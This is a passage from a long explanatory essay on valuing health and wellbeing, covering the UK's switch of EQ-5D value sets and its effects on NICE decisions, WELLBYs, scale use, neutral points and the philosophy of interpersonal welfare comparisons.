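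Ignorance cannot fully explain the difference either. In *Misremembering Colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) interviewed people whose colostomies had been reversed. These former patients had lived with a colostomy, yet they valued life with one less than current patients did. Either they remembered it as worse than it was, or current patients judge it more favourably than they will later.

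NICE's division of labour doesn't remove these effects, because patients still fill in the questionnaire. A wheelchair user who has reorganised their working life may truthfully report no problems with usual activities. That answer raises the patient's quality-of-life weight, even though the public never learns about the adaptation.

### The case for each source of values

One argument for using the public's values is that a health service is a form of insurance, which taxpayers fund before they know which illnesses they will get, so they should decide which losses it covers. There is also a practical reason, which is that a single sample of the public can value every health state on the same scale. If each patient group valued its own condition, a difference between two weights might only reflect who had answered. Some patients, such as people with advanced dementia, also cannot do the interviews.

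Adaptation can also come from resignation. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who are deprived for a long time learn to want little, and that their contentment is a poor measure of how well they live. If people with a colostomy rate their lives at 0.92, a cure can add at most 0.08 QALYs per person per year, however much they would welcome it.

The main argument for using patients' values is that patients know the health states they are valuing. Insurance works badly when buyers misunderstand the risks, so the insurance argument depends on the public being informed. The public's answers may also reflect fear of disability or prejudice, which would lower the weights and make disabled people's extra years of life count for less.

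Researchers can try to combine the perspectives of patients and the public by telling members of the public how patients live before asking them to value a health state. This fills some gaps in their knowledge, but whoever writes the briefing can influence the result. A video of a patient's first month on dialysis would probably produce different weights from one of their fifth year. NICE has kept to the simpler rule that values should come from a representative sample of the UK population.

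### The UK's change of values

The UK's recent switch from the three-level to the five-level EQ-5D shows directly how much the values matter. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* lists changes in the population, healthcare and public awareness of health among the reasons for replacing the 1990s weights.

Biz and colleagues had access to the models behind 39 past decisions, so they could replace the weights and leave survival, costs and everything else alone. The patients in those appraisals had no scores on the new scale. To estimate them, the researchers used a survey in which 50,000 people had completed both versions of the questionnaire in random order. A statistical model predicts from it how people with a given set of three-level answers would respond to the five-level version. The results depended heavily on what a treatment does:

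| Type of treatment | Decisions | QALYs gained, average change | Cost per QALY, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other conditions, longer life | 11 | Rose in 7, fell in 4 | Fell in 7, rose in 4 |
| Other conditions, no longer life | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

Every cancer treatment gained QALYs and every treatment in the bottom row lost them. The bottom row includes drugs for migraine, eczema, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis.

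This is because the new weights are higher and closer together. The worst states have almost the same weight in both value sets, about −0.59 and −0.57, but the average over all possible states rose from 0.137 to 0.322. Much of the difference comes from the old value set's N3 term, the extra deduction for extreme problems. All but one of the states it applied to had a weight below 0.5. When Biz and colleagues converted the weights in the 39 models, nearly all the weights went up, and the lowest went up most.

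A treatment that improves health earns the difference between two weights, while one that lengthens life earns the full weight of each added year. The following figures are illustrative, chosen to be close to the averages above:

| Treatment | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years in better health | 10 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 4.0 QALYs | 10 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 2.5 QALYs |
| Two extra years of life | 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 QALYs | 2 × 0.73 = 1.46 QALYs |

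If the first treatment costs an extra £100,000 and the second an extra £39,000, changing the values raises the first treatment's cost per QALY from £25,000 to £40,000 and lowers the second's from £30,000 to about £26,700. The first treatment therefore moves from the bottom of NICE's threshold range to above the top. Software that ranks treatments by cost per QALY would reverse their order, even though neither treatment's effects have changed.

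Some treatments both improve health and extend life, which explains the mixed results in the middle row of the first table. With the weights in the example, the switch reduces the gain from each year of improved health by 0.15 QALYs and increases the gain from each year added at the better level by 0.05. A treatment would need to add three years for every year it improves to keep the same total gain.

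The 39 decisions are not a representative sample, so the averages are a poor guide to the total effect on the health service's budget. The direction of the changes is more certain because it follows from the two value sets. Biz and colleagues published results using list prices to protect confidential discounts, but found the same pattern with the discounted prices.

The questionnaire, the interview method and the statistical model all changed along with the respondents, so not all of the change can be attributed to public opinion. Among the dimensions, anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for relatively less, but OHE warns that different questions may account for some of this.

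OHE also points to a conflict between two ways of asking the public. In a valuation interview, people think about their own health. Other studies ask how the health service should set its priorities, and when asked about end-of-life care, many respondents would rather improve patients' quality of life than extend their lives. The new value set instead moves NICE's calculations towards extending life. The same person could sincerely give both answers, because they might want every possible month for themselves and still think that a public service should spend its money on relieving pain.

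### Who loses from the switch

NICE's *Modular update* (2026), an equality assessment of the new values, tried to identify patients who might lose out. Its reviewers looked through 214 recent appraisals and found 39 of treatments that do not lengthen life, counting the cases from Biz and colleagues. The conditions treated include multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy, Parkinson's disease, endometriosis and hearing loss. NICE concluded that the change was likely to have a disproportionate adverse effect on disabled people with such conditions, and acknowledged the potential for indirect discrimination. Other disabled people stand to benefit, including people with cancer, which counts as a disability in UK equality law.

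NICE decided that greater accuracy justified the change. To limit the harm, it promised to brief its committees on who might be affected and remind them that they can already accept a higher cost per QALY when a treatment reduces health inequalities, or use another questionnaire when the EQ-5D is poorly suited to a condition. These safeguards all depend on a committee noticing the problem. NICE's extra weight for severe conditions offers little help, since it changed in only 2 of 57 decisions and fell in both.

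NICE also expects little effect on patients' access to treatments. It argues that most of the drugs in the bottom row bring very small QALY gains, so even a small price cut could greatly reduce their cost per QALY. But if a treatment's QALYs fall by 37 per cent, its extra cost must also fall by 37 per cent to restore the old ratio, however small the gain was. A drug that costs £10,000 and saves £9,000 of other care has an extra cost of £1,000, so a price cut of 3.7 per cent is enough. A drug that saves no other care needs a price cut of the full 37 per cent. NICE bases its expectation on confidential prices, which outsiders cannot check.

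*NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that NICE confirmed the adoption in an interim methods statement in August 2026. Lamb writes for the ABPI, the trade body of the British pharmaceutical industry. The ABPI had done its own assessment of 71 appraisals, found the same pattern as Biz and colleagues, and warned that patients could lose access to some medicines. Its members have an interest in generous valuations, but they also make many of the cancer drugs that gain from the change.

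Under the plan NICE put out for consultation in April, the new values apply only to evaluations that begin after the change, and NICE will not reopen earlier decisions solely because the values changed. Two similar migraine drugs could get different decisions because one company applied a year earlier. Anyone who trains or tests software on NICE's past decisions will also be using data that mixes two sets of values.

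### What an average hides

So far "the public's value" has meant an average, but members of the public disagree widely. Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare*, examined the individual answers behind the new UK value set. Both had advised on the value-set study, Manski on its steering group and Mullahy on its quality-control team.

They compare the mean with quantiles. Half the respondents gave an answer at or below the median, a quarter at or below the lower quartile, and three quarters at or below the upper quartile.

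If nine people out of ten value a state at 0.5 and the tenth values it at −1, the mean is 0.35 and the median is 0.5. If the interview had allowed the tenth person to answer −4, the mean would drop to 0.05 and the median would stay the same. A mean therefore gives more influence to people with extreme answers. The mean also depends on how low the interview lets them go, or on a model's estimate of how much lower they would have gone. For the worst state, 55555, the raw answers average −0.480, but the official weight is −0.567, partly because the Tobit model allows for values below −1. Manski and Mullahy criticise such models as fragile, because the estimates can change if people's true values do not follow a bell curve.

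Two states from the UK data show how much the choice of statistic can matter. A person in state 55333 cannot walk, wash or dress, and has moderate problems in the other three dimensions. A person in state 35143 cannot wash or dress, and has moderate trouble walking, severe pain and moderate anxiety, but no problems with usual activities. Manski and Mullahy give the quantiles as ranges because the interviews measure each respondent's value only roughly.

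| | State 55333 | State 35143 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Lower quartile | 0 or below | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Median | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| Upper quartile | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The two states are equally bad by the mean, but 35143 is worse by the median, so a program that used the median and could prevent only one of them would prevent 35143. A program that used the lower quartile would prevent 55333, which at least a quarter of respondents considered no better than being dead. Fewer than 90 people valued each state, so the exact figures are uncertain. The mean and the median differ most for a few states, including 55333, and are nearly equal for mild ones. The mean for 11211 is 0.954, and the median is between 0.95 and 1.

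The median also has a theoretical advantage, because it depends only on the order of people's values. Stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the same person in the middle. Manski and Mullahy still need some way to compare people, so they assume that a given number of healthy years counts the same for everyone.

Defenders of the mean can reply that strength of feeling ought to matter. The median is the same whether 40 per cent of people would find a state unbearable or merely dislike it. A lower quantile gives more weight to these people, and the lowest depends only on the worst-off person, as in John Rawls's theory of justice. Manski and Mullahy do not recommend a particular quantile. They argue that the choice reflects how much a planner dislikes inequality, and that health services should stop treating the mean as the only reasonable option.

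A program that used medians instead of means would have to keep every respondent's answers, calculate each person's total, and then take the median of those totals. Replacing each mean in a value set with a median would not work, because the sum of the medians can differ from the median of the totals. Suppose three people value a year in one state at 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and a year in another at 0.9, 0.5 and 0 respectively. Each state has a median of 0.5, so adding the medians gives 1 QALY for one year in each state. But the three people's own totals are 0.9, 1 and 0.9, which have a median of 0.9.

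## Measuring wellbeing directly with life satisfaction

All the health weights described so far come from people who imagine a state of health and decide what they would give up to avoid it. Some economists instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, find out which of them are ill, bereaved or out of work, and estimate how much each circumstance changes the satisfaction they report. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for comparing policies, explains that the resulting values are based on past experience, not predictions.

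Life satisfaction also covers more than the EQ-5D, which has no question about grief, loneliness, debt or damp housing. A widow who misses her husband loses QALYs only if she reports worse anxiety or depression, or a problem in one of the other four areas of health, but her life satisfaction rating can reflect the loss directly. HM Treasury's wellbeing guidance lists relationships among the biggest influences on wellbeing. Income matters too, but extra income matters less as people get richer.

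A study for Anglian Water, an English water company, used both approaches to value the harm from flooding. One set of estimates came from asking customers what they would pay to avoid a flood, and the other from the life satisfaction of customers whose area had flooded. The life satisfaction estimates were 1.3 to 2.3 times as high, depending on the type of flood. HM Treasury suggests that this is partly because the payment survey asked about a lower risk of flooding, while the other customers had lived through a flood. Unmeasured differences between flooded and unflooded households may also have contributed.

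### Building a wellbeing-year

HM Treasury illustrates the calculation with an imaginary support group for patients in deprived areas, which costs £550 per person. The patients answer the life satisfaction question on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). During the 12 weeks of the programme their average answer is 0.7 points higher than it would have been, and for the rest of the year it is 0.5 points higher. The average gain over the year is

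(12 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.5) ÷ 52 ≈ 0.55.

Each patient therefore gains about 0.55 wellbeing-years. Treatment costs £550 per patient, so the cost per wellbeing-year is £550 ÷ 0.55 = £1,000. A programme for 200 patients would produce about 110 wellbeing-years. If the patients' families also became more satisfied, the analyst would add their gains to the total.

The effect on life satisfaction is the hardest number to find. HM Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials, followed by chance events that work like a trial, such as lottery wins. It has less confidence in one-off comparisons of people who chose different things, because happy people may choose differently. It has almost none in very small trials of trivial interventions with imprecise measures. How long an effect lasts is also uncertain, because people adapt. Multiplying a first-year effect by ten to estimate the benefit over ten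 years will overstate the benefit of anything people get used to.

A study of homeless households illustrates these difficulties. Roberts, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the wellbeing impacts of temporary accommodation and social housing*, surveyed 2,007 people in temporary accommodation and 334 who had moved from it into social housing in the previous three years. After adjusting for health, finances and other characteristics, they found that life satisfaction was 0.86 points higher in social housing. For comparison, they cite a gain of 0.5 points for moving from unemployment into a job.

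Nobody followed the same tenants through the move, so the 0.86 is a difference between two groups at one time. Families who had already been rehoused may have differed from the others in ways the survey didn't measure. The estimate also depends on what the analyst holds constant. When Roberts and colleagues also controlled for safety, privacy and the quality of the home, the gap shrank to about 0.36. They kept the larger figure because a safer and better home is part of what the move provides. That is reasonable, but a program that takes 0.86 from a table of effects will have no record of the choice.

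### What the UK Treasury thinks a wellbeing-year is worth

To compare a gain in life satisfaction with the cost of a policy, analysts need to value the gain in money. HM Treasury recommends £13,000 per wellbeing-year in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Its February 2026 manual still refers readers to the 2021 guidance for this value. When an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she announced no new figure (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). Analysts adjust the 2019 value for inflation and income growth. Roberts and colleagues value their 0.86 points at £13,771 per adult per year in 2024 prices, or about £16,000 per wellbeing-year.

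*Wellbeing discussion paper* (MacLennan and Stead, 2021) explains where the £13,000 comes from. The lower end of the range is based on the Treasury's value for a QALY, £70,158 in 2019 prices. People without health problems report an average life satisfaction of about 8, and MacLennan and Stead assume that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY therefore corresponds to 8 − 1 = 7 points for a year, and one point for a year is worth £70,158 ÷ 7 = £10,023.

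The upper end comes from an experiment in which 282 people each made ten choices between two options. The results imply that life satisfaction rises by 1.96 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of household income, so a 10 per cent rise in income adds about 0.19 points (1.96 × ln 1.1). The £13,000 figure is the midpoint of the range.

Both ends of the range therefore depend on what people say they would pay or choose, since the Treasury's value for a QALY also comes from a survey of willingness to pay. Measuring a benefit in wellbeing-years doesn't require people to imagine trades, but pricing a wellbeing-year in this way does. The alternative would be to observe how extra income affects life satisfaction, for instance among lottery winners. Studies of this kind often find small effects. If life satisfaction rises by only 0.35 points per unit of log income, one point for one year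 is worth around £80,000, more than the Treasury's value for a whole year of life. MacLennan and Stead rejected such figures as inconsistent with the values other departments use, which is more a matter of administrative convenience than evidence that the figures are wrong.

The health service puts a much lower price on a wellbeing-year: if seven wellbeing-years equal one QALY, NICE's upper threshold of £35,000 per QALY comes to £5,000 per wellbeing-year. The Treasury's figure is an estimate of what a benefit is worth to people, while NICE's threshold is a limit on what the health service pays for it. Software that used the Treasury's figure for housing and NICE's for medicine would move money from medicine to housing even where the two did equal good.

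### Equal steps

Any average of life satisfaction treats all the steps on the scale as equal. Suppose two people in one town answer 5 and 5, and two people in another answer 2 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4.5, so the first town is ahead. If the steps actually grow larger towards the top, so that the true values are the squares of the answers, the averages become 25 and 26.5. The second town is then ahead, even though squaring keeps the individual answers in the same order.

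In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects most research on happiness. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group they compare. Unless the two curves have exactly the same spread, some stretching of the scale will reverse the ranking of the groups. Bond and Lang reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of research, using transformations they considered plausible. In an earlier version, they found that whether men had become happier relative to women depended on the assumed shape of the distribution.

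Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that a reversal is possible only if a circumstance affects happy and unhappy people differently. Even then, people would usually have to use the scale very unevenly, with some steps many times as large as others. Kaiser and Vendrik found in German survey data that a reversal was impossible or implausible for almost all the common explanatory factors.

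Another reply draws on what people do after they answer. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia over time. The less satisfied people were with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave it later, and the relationship was nearly a straight line. This shows that the numbers carry real information. It is weaker evidence that the steps on the scale are equal, because the tendency to leave may rise unevenly with unhappiness. If people also convert their feelings into numbers unevenly, the two curves can combine into a straight line.

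These replies support the direction of an effect more than its size, and software that ranks policies needs both. Two thirds of the respondents in temporary accommodation rated their lives below 5. If a point in that part of the scale represented half as much wellbeing as a point higher up, the 0.86-point gain from rehousing would equal only 0.43 points higher up. Someone higher up the scale who gained 0.5 points from finding a job would then benefit more.

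### Using the scale alike

Even if every step on the scale is the same size for any one person, it may be larger for one person than for another. Suppose one patient uses the whole scale from 0 to 10, and another never goes below 3 or above 7. If a treatment does them equal good and raises the first patient's answer by 2 points, it will raise the second's by only 0.8. A patient who always answers one point higher than others with the same wellbeing will still show the same gain, because the extra point is there both before and after the treatment. But the extra point does affect the result when a treatment adds years of life, because each added year is counted at the patient's full score.

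In a large trial, people with wide and narrow scales should be spread evenly between the two arms, so these differences mostly average out. They matter more when analysts compare groups that may answer differently, such as countries or generations, and most when software compares two individuals. Bond and Lang tested whether people report their happiness in the same way and consistently rejected the idea. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* is more optimistic, arguing that respondents want to be understood and so interpret the scale as they expect others to. Philosophers have a more basic doubt about whether anyone could verify that two people use the scale the same way.

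Researchers can test for differences in scale use with vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people that every respondent rates. If one respondent rates two fictional lives at 3 and 7, and another rates the same lives at 4 and 6, one point on the second respondent's scale equals two points on the first's. If the second respondent rates their own life at 6.5, that converts to 7 + 2 × 0.5 = 8 on the first respondent's scale.

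The corrections can be large. Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest (2007) compared how often Dutch and American adults said that a health problem limited their work, and found that differences in how they used the scale accounted for roughly half of the gap between the countries. *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini and colleagues, 2014) used vignettes to correct the life satisfaction ratings of people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Differences in scale use explained much of the variation between countries, and the correction changed their ranking.

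Vignettes also have a weakness, because respondents fill in missing details about the fictional person and may judge strangers by a different standard from themselves. Benjamin and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, broadened the method to calibration questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone. They found that about 3,350 American respondents differed substantially in how they used the scales, and that these differences were related to characteristics such as age. Correcting for them changed some standard findings but not others. The Treasury's method does not correct for these differences and treats a point as worth the same to everyone.

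### The neutral point

To value extra years of life, analysts need a neutral point, the satisfaction score that is no better or worse than being dead. An extra year at a satisfaction of 7 is worth 7 wellbeing-years if the neutral point is 0, but 2 if it is 5.

Very little evidence exists on where the neutral point lies. In 1999, Frijters looked for the level of satisfaction at which people become indifferent between living and dying. In 2018, Peasgood and colleagues used a similar approach with a small British sample and estimated it at about 2, but respondents found the low end of the scale hard to imagine.

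MacLennan and Stead thought 2 was too high and settled on 1, because far more people report a life satisfaction of 2 or below than take their own lives. This argument is weak, because people in great distress may go on living for their families, out of fear of dying, or because they expect things to improve. MacLennan and Stead call the assumption uncertain and ask for more research.

Choosing 1 or 2 as the neutral point can change a decision. Suppose a hospital can either give one patient ten more years at a satisfaction of 8, or offer fifty people counselling that raises their satisfaction by 1.3 points for a year. The counselling produces 65 wellbeing-years. Saving the patient produces 70 if the neutral point is 1 and 60 if it is 2. A neutral point of 2 would also raise the lower end of the Treasury's price range from £10,023 to £11,693 (£70,158 ÷ 6).

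Any neutral point above 0 gives some living people a negative score. About a fifth of the respondents in temporary accommodation answered 0. With a neutral point of 1, each further year of their lives would count as −1 wellbeing-years, so a program that maximised the total would let them die even if saving them cost nothing. With a neutral point of 5, the same would be true of two thirds of the group. A designer can prevent this by valuing every added year at the population average, but then the value of staying alive no longer depends on what the person reported.

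### When QALYs and wellbeing-years disagree

Under the older UK value set for the EQ-5D, someone whose only problem is some trouble walking has a weight of 1 − 0.081 − 0.069 = 0.850, and someone with only moderate anxiety or depression has a weight of 1 − 0.081 − 0.071 = 0.848. In the interviews used to set these weights, the public was willing to give up about 15 per cent of a lifespan to avoid either state. Dolan and Metcalfe (2012), in *Valuing Health*, compared such preferences with people's reported wellbeing and found that moderate anxiety or depression was associated with about ten times as large a loss of life satisfaction as some trouble walking.

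Suppose that, for one year, one programme cures 1,200 people of trouble walking and another cures 1,000 people of moderate anxiety or depression. The first gains 1,200 × 0.150 = 180 QALYs and the second 1,000 × 0.152 = 152, so an automated system that maximises QALYs would fund the first. If curing trouble walking adds 0.1 points of life satisfaction and curing anxiety or depression adds ten times as much, the first programme produces 120 wellbeing-years and the second 1,000.

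Supporters of life satisfaction read this as evidence that healthy people misjudge illness, overlooking how well most people adapt to mobility problems and underestimating how much depression affects the rest of life. But depression may make people judge their lives more harshly, which would inflate the ratio. The ratio also reflects an association, which doesn't show how much a cure would help. The new UK value set gives anxiety and depression relatively more weight and mobility relatively less, so the two measures may now disagree less about these conditions.

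The two measures will still give different values to effects outside health. At the Treasury's rate of seven points per QALY, the 0.86-point gain in life satisfaction from moving into social housing is worth 0.12 QALYs a year. A QALY analysis would count only the move's effects on health, and Roberts and colleagues found no significant difference in anxiety between the two groups of tenants.

Life satisfaction has the opposite problem, in that it does not reflect small changes in risk. A warning system that cuts someone's risk of dying this year from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 will not change how satisfied they are, even if it saves a hundred lives in a population of a million. HM Treasury advises against using life satisfaction for marginal changes such as small improvements in road safety. Analysts can count the years of life saved instead, but then they need the neutral point again.

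WELLBYs may also work less well for people with severe illness. *Using WELLBYs to demonstrate the social value of social prescribing*, by Dayson, Wilson and colleagues, evaluated an English programme that offered activities in nature to people with poor mental health. They estimated a social return of £2.38 to £5.90 for every pound spent. The method worked well for cheap or moderately priced activities aimed at people with mild or moderate needs. It was less effective for expensive support aimed at people with severe needs, where they suggest that clinical measures may be more suitable.

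Life satisfaction already reflects the effects of better health, so HM Treasury warns that adding the two measures together would count the same benefit twice.

### Combined measures

One compromise keeps the QALY but takes its weights from life satisfaction. Researchers estimate the average satisfaction of people in each state of health and convert it to a scale on which being dead is 0. With the Treasury's reference points of 1 and 8, the formula is

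weight = (average satisfaction − 1) ÷ 7.

People in the UK who describe their health as very bad report an average satisfaction of about 5, which gives a weight of 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. With a neutral point of 2, the weight would be 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. With these weights, better health can add much less than with the EQ-5D's, because the EQ-5D gives the worst states negative values. The weights also depend on who answers the survey, and people in the worst health are often too ill to take part.

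*Quality adjusted life years based on health and consumption* (Cookson, Skarda and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the ordinary health weight for what a person can afford to consume. The measure counts good years, where one good year is a year in full health at a standard level of consumption. Someone has to choose the standard level, the minimum level at which life in full health would be no better than being dead, and how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises.

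Suppose that the standard is £24,000 a year, the minimum is £1,500, and every doubling of consumption is worth the same. There are four doublings between the minimum and the standard, so each is worth 0.25 good years per year. A person with a health weight of 0.9 who consumes £6,000 a year is two doublings below the standard, and so has 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 good years per year. Doubling their consumption would raise this to 0.65, while restoring them to full health would raise it to 0.5. A government can therefore compare a cash benefit with a treatment without asking anyone how satisfied they are, but the measure leaves out grief and loneliness except through their effects on health.

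*Years of good life is a well-being indicator designed to serve research on sustainability* (Lutz et al., 2021) counts whole years instead of adjusting them. A year counts only if the person lives above the poverty line, has no serious physical or cognitive limitations and is satisfied with life. By this measure, a 20-year-old woman in Sweden could expect 58 more good years, and one in Yemen 10. The method requires a minimum for each condition, but not equal steps on the satisfaction scale or a neutral point. However, it doesn't count changes that don't cross a minimum, so a treatment that raises someone's satisfaction from 1 to 3 adds nothing if the minimum is 5.

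## Can one person's welfare be compared with another's?

Vignettes correct for differences in how people use a satisfaction scale only if everyone sees the same fictional life as equally good. If that is in doubt, researchers need another way to compare people's experiences. Economists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such a way exists. The argument affects QALYs and wellbeing-years because both add one person's gains to another's.

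### How a total can reverse

Suppose a hospital has one course of a drug and two patients who need it, Ana and Ben. The numbers in the table represent each patient's preferences, including preferences between gambles.

| | Ana gets the drug | Ben gets the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |

A program that maximises the total gives the drug to Ben. But as with Ines and Karl, the zero and unit of each person's numbers are arbitrary, so we can replace Ana's utility function *u* with 10*u* + 3. Her numbers are then 93 and 73, and the totals become 96 and 79. The program now gives the drug to Ana, although neither patient's preferences have changed.

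The 3 doesn't affect which total is larger, because it raises both equally. The reversal comes from the 10, which determines how much a step on Ana's scale counts relative to a step on Ben's. The economist William Stanley Jevons recognized this problem in the nineteenth century. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody would ever discover the difference if it applied equally to everything.

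### Robbins on comparisons as value judgements

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) used this doubt to attack a popular argument for redistribution. Many English economists had concluded that taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor must raise total satisfaction, provided that production does not suffer, because an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds they have. Robbins accepted this premise about a single person but denied that it supports any comparison between two people.

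Robbins argued that if two economists disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask A or watch what A buys. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking doesn't help, because A and B may each claim to get more. A blood test doesn't help either, because it doesn't measure satisfaction. Robbins also imagined a visitor who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste. Robbins wrote that we could call this claim hateful but could not prove it false, any more than we could prove our own assumption that people are equal.

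Robbins concluded that comparisons of different people's welfare are "essentially normative" and have no place in pure science. Many readers thought he meant that no one should make them. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes a 1938 comment in which he rejected that reading. He called his own politics a provisional utilitarianism, and said that political calculations which do not treat people as equal are usually "morally revolting". He wanted economists to go on assuming that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, but to admit that it was an ethical assumption.

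Robbins concludes that comparing people's welfare is a value judgement because no test can settle the comparison. But whether Ana suffers more than Ben seems to be a question about Ana and Ben, and it could have a true answer that nobody can find. Robbins would also have to show that there is no true answer, and the lack of a test does not show that.

### Everyday judgements and other minds

People compare welfare all the time, and some of their judgements are hard to doubt. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Zara, whose family is healthy, safe and comfortable, and Juan, whose family is suffering in a concentration camp. On any account of welfare, Zara is better off. Robbins knew that people make such judgements, but he thought they were conventions because they differ between times and places. That description fits beliefs about caste better than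 it fits the judgement about Zara and Juan.

Pivato also points out that people compare different minds within a single life. Someone who says they enjoy the piano more now than they did as a teenager is comparing two people with different tastes. Someone deciding whether to start psychotherapy, or to try an addictive drug, has to compare the people they might become. But memory is an uncertain guide to such comparisons. The former colostomy patients described earlier had lived with a colostomy, yet they valued that life less than current patients did. Ana doesn't have even this guide when she compares her welfare with Ben's, because she has no memory of being him.

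Another reply to Robbins is that if we cannot compare people's pains because we cannot observe them directly, then it seems we cannot tell that another person is in pain either. Yet doctors use a patient's face, voice and behaviour to conclude that the patient is in pain.

In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) develops this reply by analogy with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. Both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" fit the evidence. Translators choose the simpler version, so translation remains possible even though the evidence alone does not determine which translation to use.

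List then works out how much evidence a comparison would take. A person's choices between gambles don't fix the zero or the unit of their utility scale, as in Ana's example. Suppose that researchers also had a perfect bodily signal, which grew stronger in each person whenever that person gained more. They could still multiply Ana's utilities by ten and assume that her body produces a tenth as much signal per unit, and both versions would fit all the data. To compare Ana with Ben, the researchers must assume that equal signals mean equal gains.

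People who think welfare is just a state of the brain may regard this assumption as true. The economist John Harsanyi defended it as a rule of method. He wrote that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". A sceptic replies that science gives no reason to assume anything about how the two people's welfare compares, including that it is equal.

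Harsanyi's rule is convincing for people who behave alike, but software that ranks patients will mostly compare people who behave differently. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same fracture, and Ana screams while Ben lies still. They may feel the same pain but express it differently, or they may be equally expressive but Ana is in more pain. Each explanation assumes one hidden difference, so neither is simpler than the other.

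### Arrow and Sen on what comparisons make possible

Without comparing Ana's welfare with Ben's, we have little basis for choosing who gets the drug. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow described how his colleagues had settled for a weaker idea of the best outcome, one in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Giving the drug to either of them meets this standard.

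Arrow investigated whether a rule could do better using only each person's own ranking of the options. He asked that it should

- work for every possible combination of rankings;
- place one option above another if everyone prefers it;
- rank any two options only by what people think of those two;
- have no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail.

With at least two people and three options, no rule that produces a consistent ranking can meet all these conditions. Majority voting, for example, can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose one person ranks three treatments X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so there is no best treatment.

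Amartya Sen (1999) explains in his Nobel lecture that replacing the rankings with cardinal numbers doesn't help. If the zero and unit can be chosen freely, two numbers give only an order. Ana's values of 9 and 7 could as well be 93 and 73, or 1 and 0. To judge whether the gap between them is large, we would have to compare it with a gap involving another option, which Arrow's conditions rule out.

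Allowing comparisons between people does remove the impossibility. Sen's framework specifies which changes to the numbers make no real difference, and requires a rule to give the same ranking before and after any such change. The next table applies several changes to Ana's and Ben's numbers. It shows who gets the drug if the hospital maximises the total, and who gets it if the hospital makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

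| Change to the numbers | Largest total | Priority to the worst off |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ben | Ben |
| Multiply Ana's by 10 | Ana | Ben |
| Add 10 to Ben's | Ben | Ana |
| Square everyone's | Ana | Ben |
| Multiply everyone's by 10 and add 3 | Ben | Ben |

Adding a constant to one person's numbers never affects which total is larger, but changing one person's unit can. The total therefore needs comparable units, though not comparable levels of welfare. Priority to the worst off needs comparable levels. It survives any stretching of the scale that applies to everyone alike, such as squaring, but not a shift in one person's zero. (It survived the change to Ana's unit by luck. If we divide her numbers by 10 instead, she is the worst off either way and receives the drug.)

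The prioritarian rule that takes square roots before adding requires a meaningful zero point, as well as comparable levels and units. In the earlier example, a rise from 4 to 9 and a rise from 25 to 36 counted equally. If we add 100 to all four numbers, the gains in square roots become 0.24 and 0.48, so the better-off person's gain counts about twice as much.

List shows that a common zero point for welfare is enough to escape Arrow's theorem, even if nothing else can be compared between people. For example, a hospital could choose the outcome with the fewest people below zero and let one named person break every tie. That rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, but it would be a bad way to decide. The theorem shows that some comparison between people is necessary, but we need other grounds for choosing among the rules that meet its conditions.

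### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that a rational and impartial planner has to add utilities. His aggregation theorem assumes that each person and the planner rank gambles by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two options whenever everyone affected is. Under these assumptions, the planner must rank the options by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

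The proof is easiest to follow with two people. The planner has no preferences beyond Ana's and Ben's, so the planner's utility can depend only on their two numbers. A coin toss between two outcomes gives Ana the midpoint of her two utilities and Ben the midpoint of his. The planner also ranks gambles by expected utility, and so must value the toss at the midpoint of the planner's own two utilities. A function that always turns midpoints into midpoints is a straight-line function, which here means

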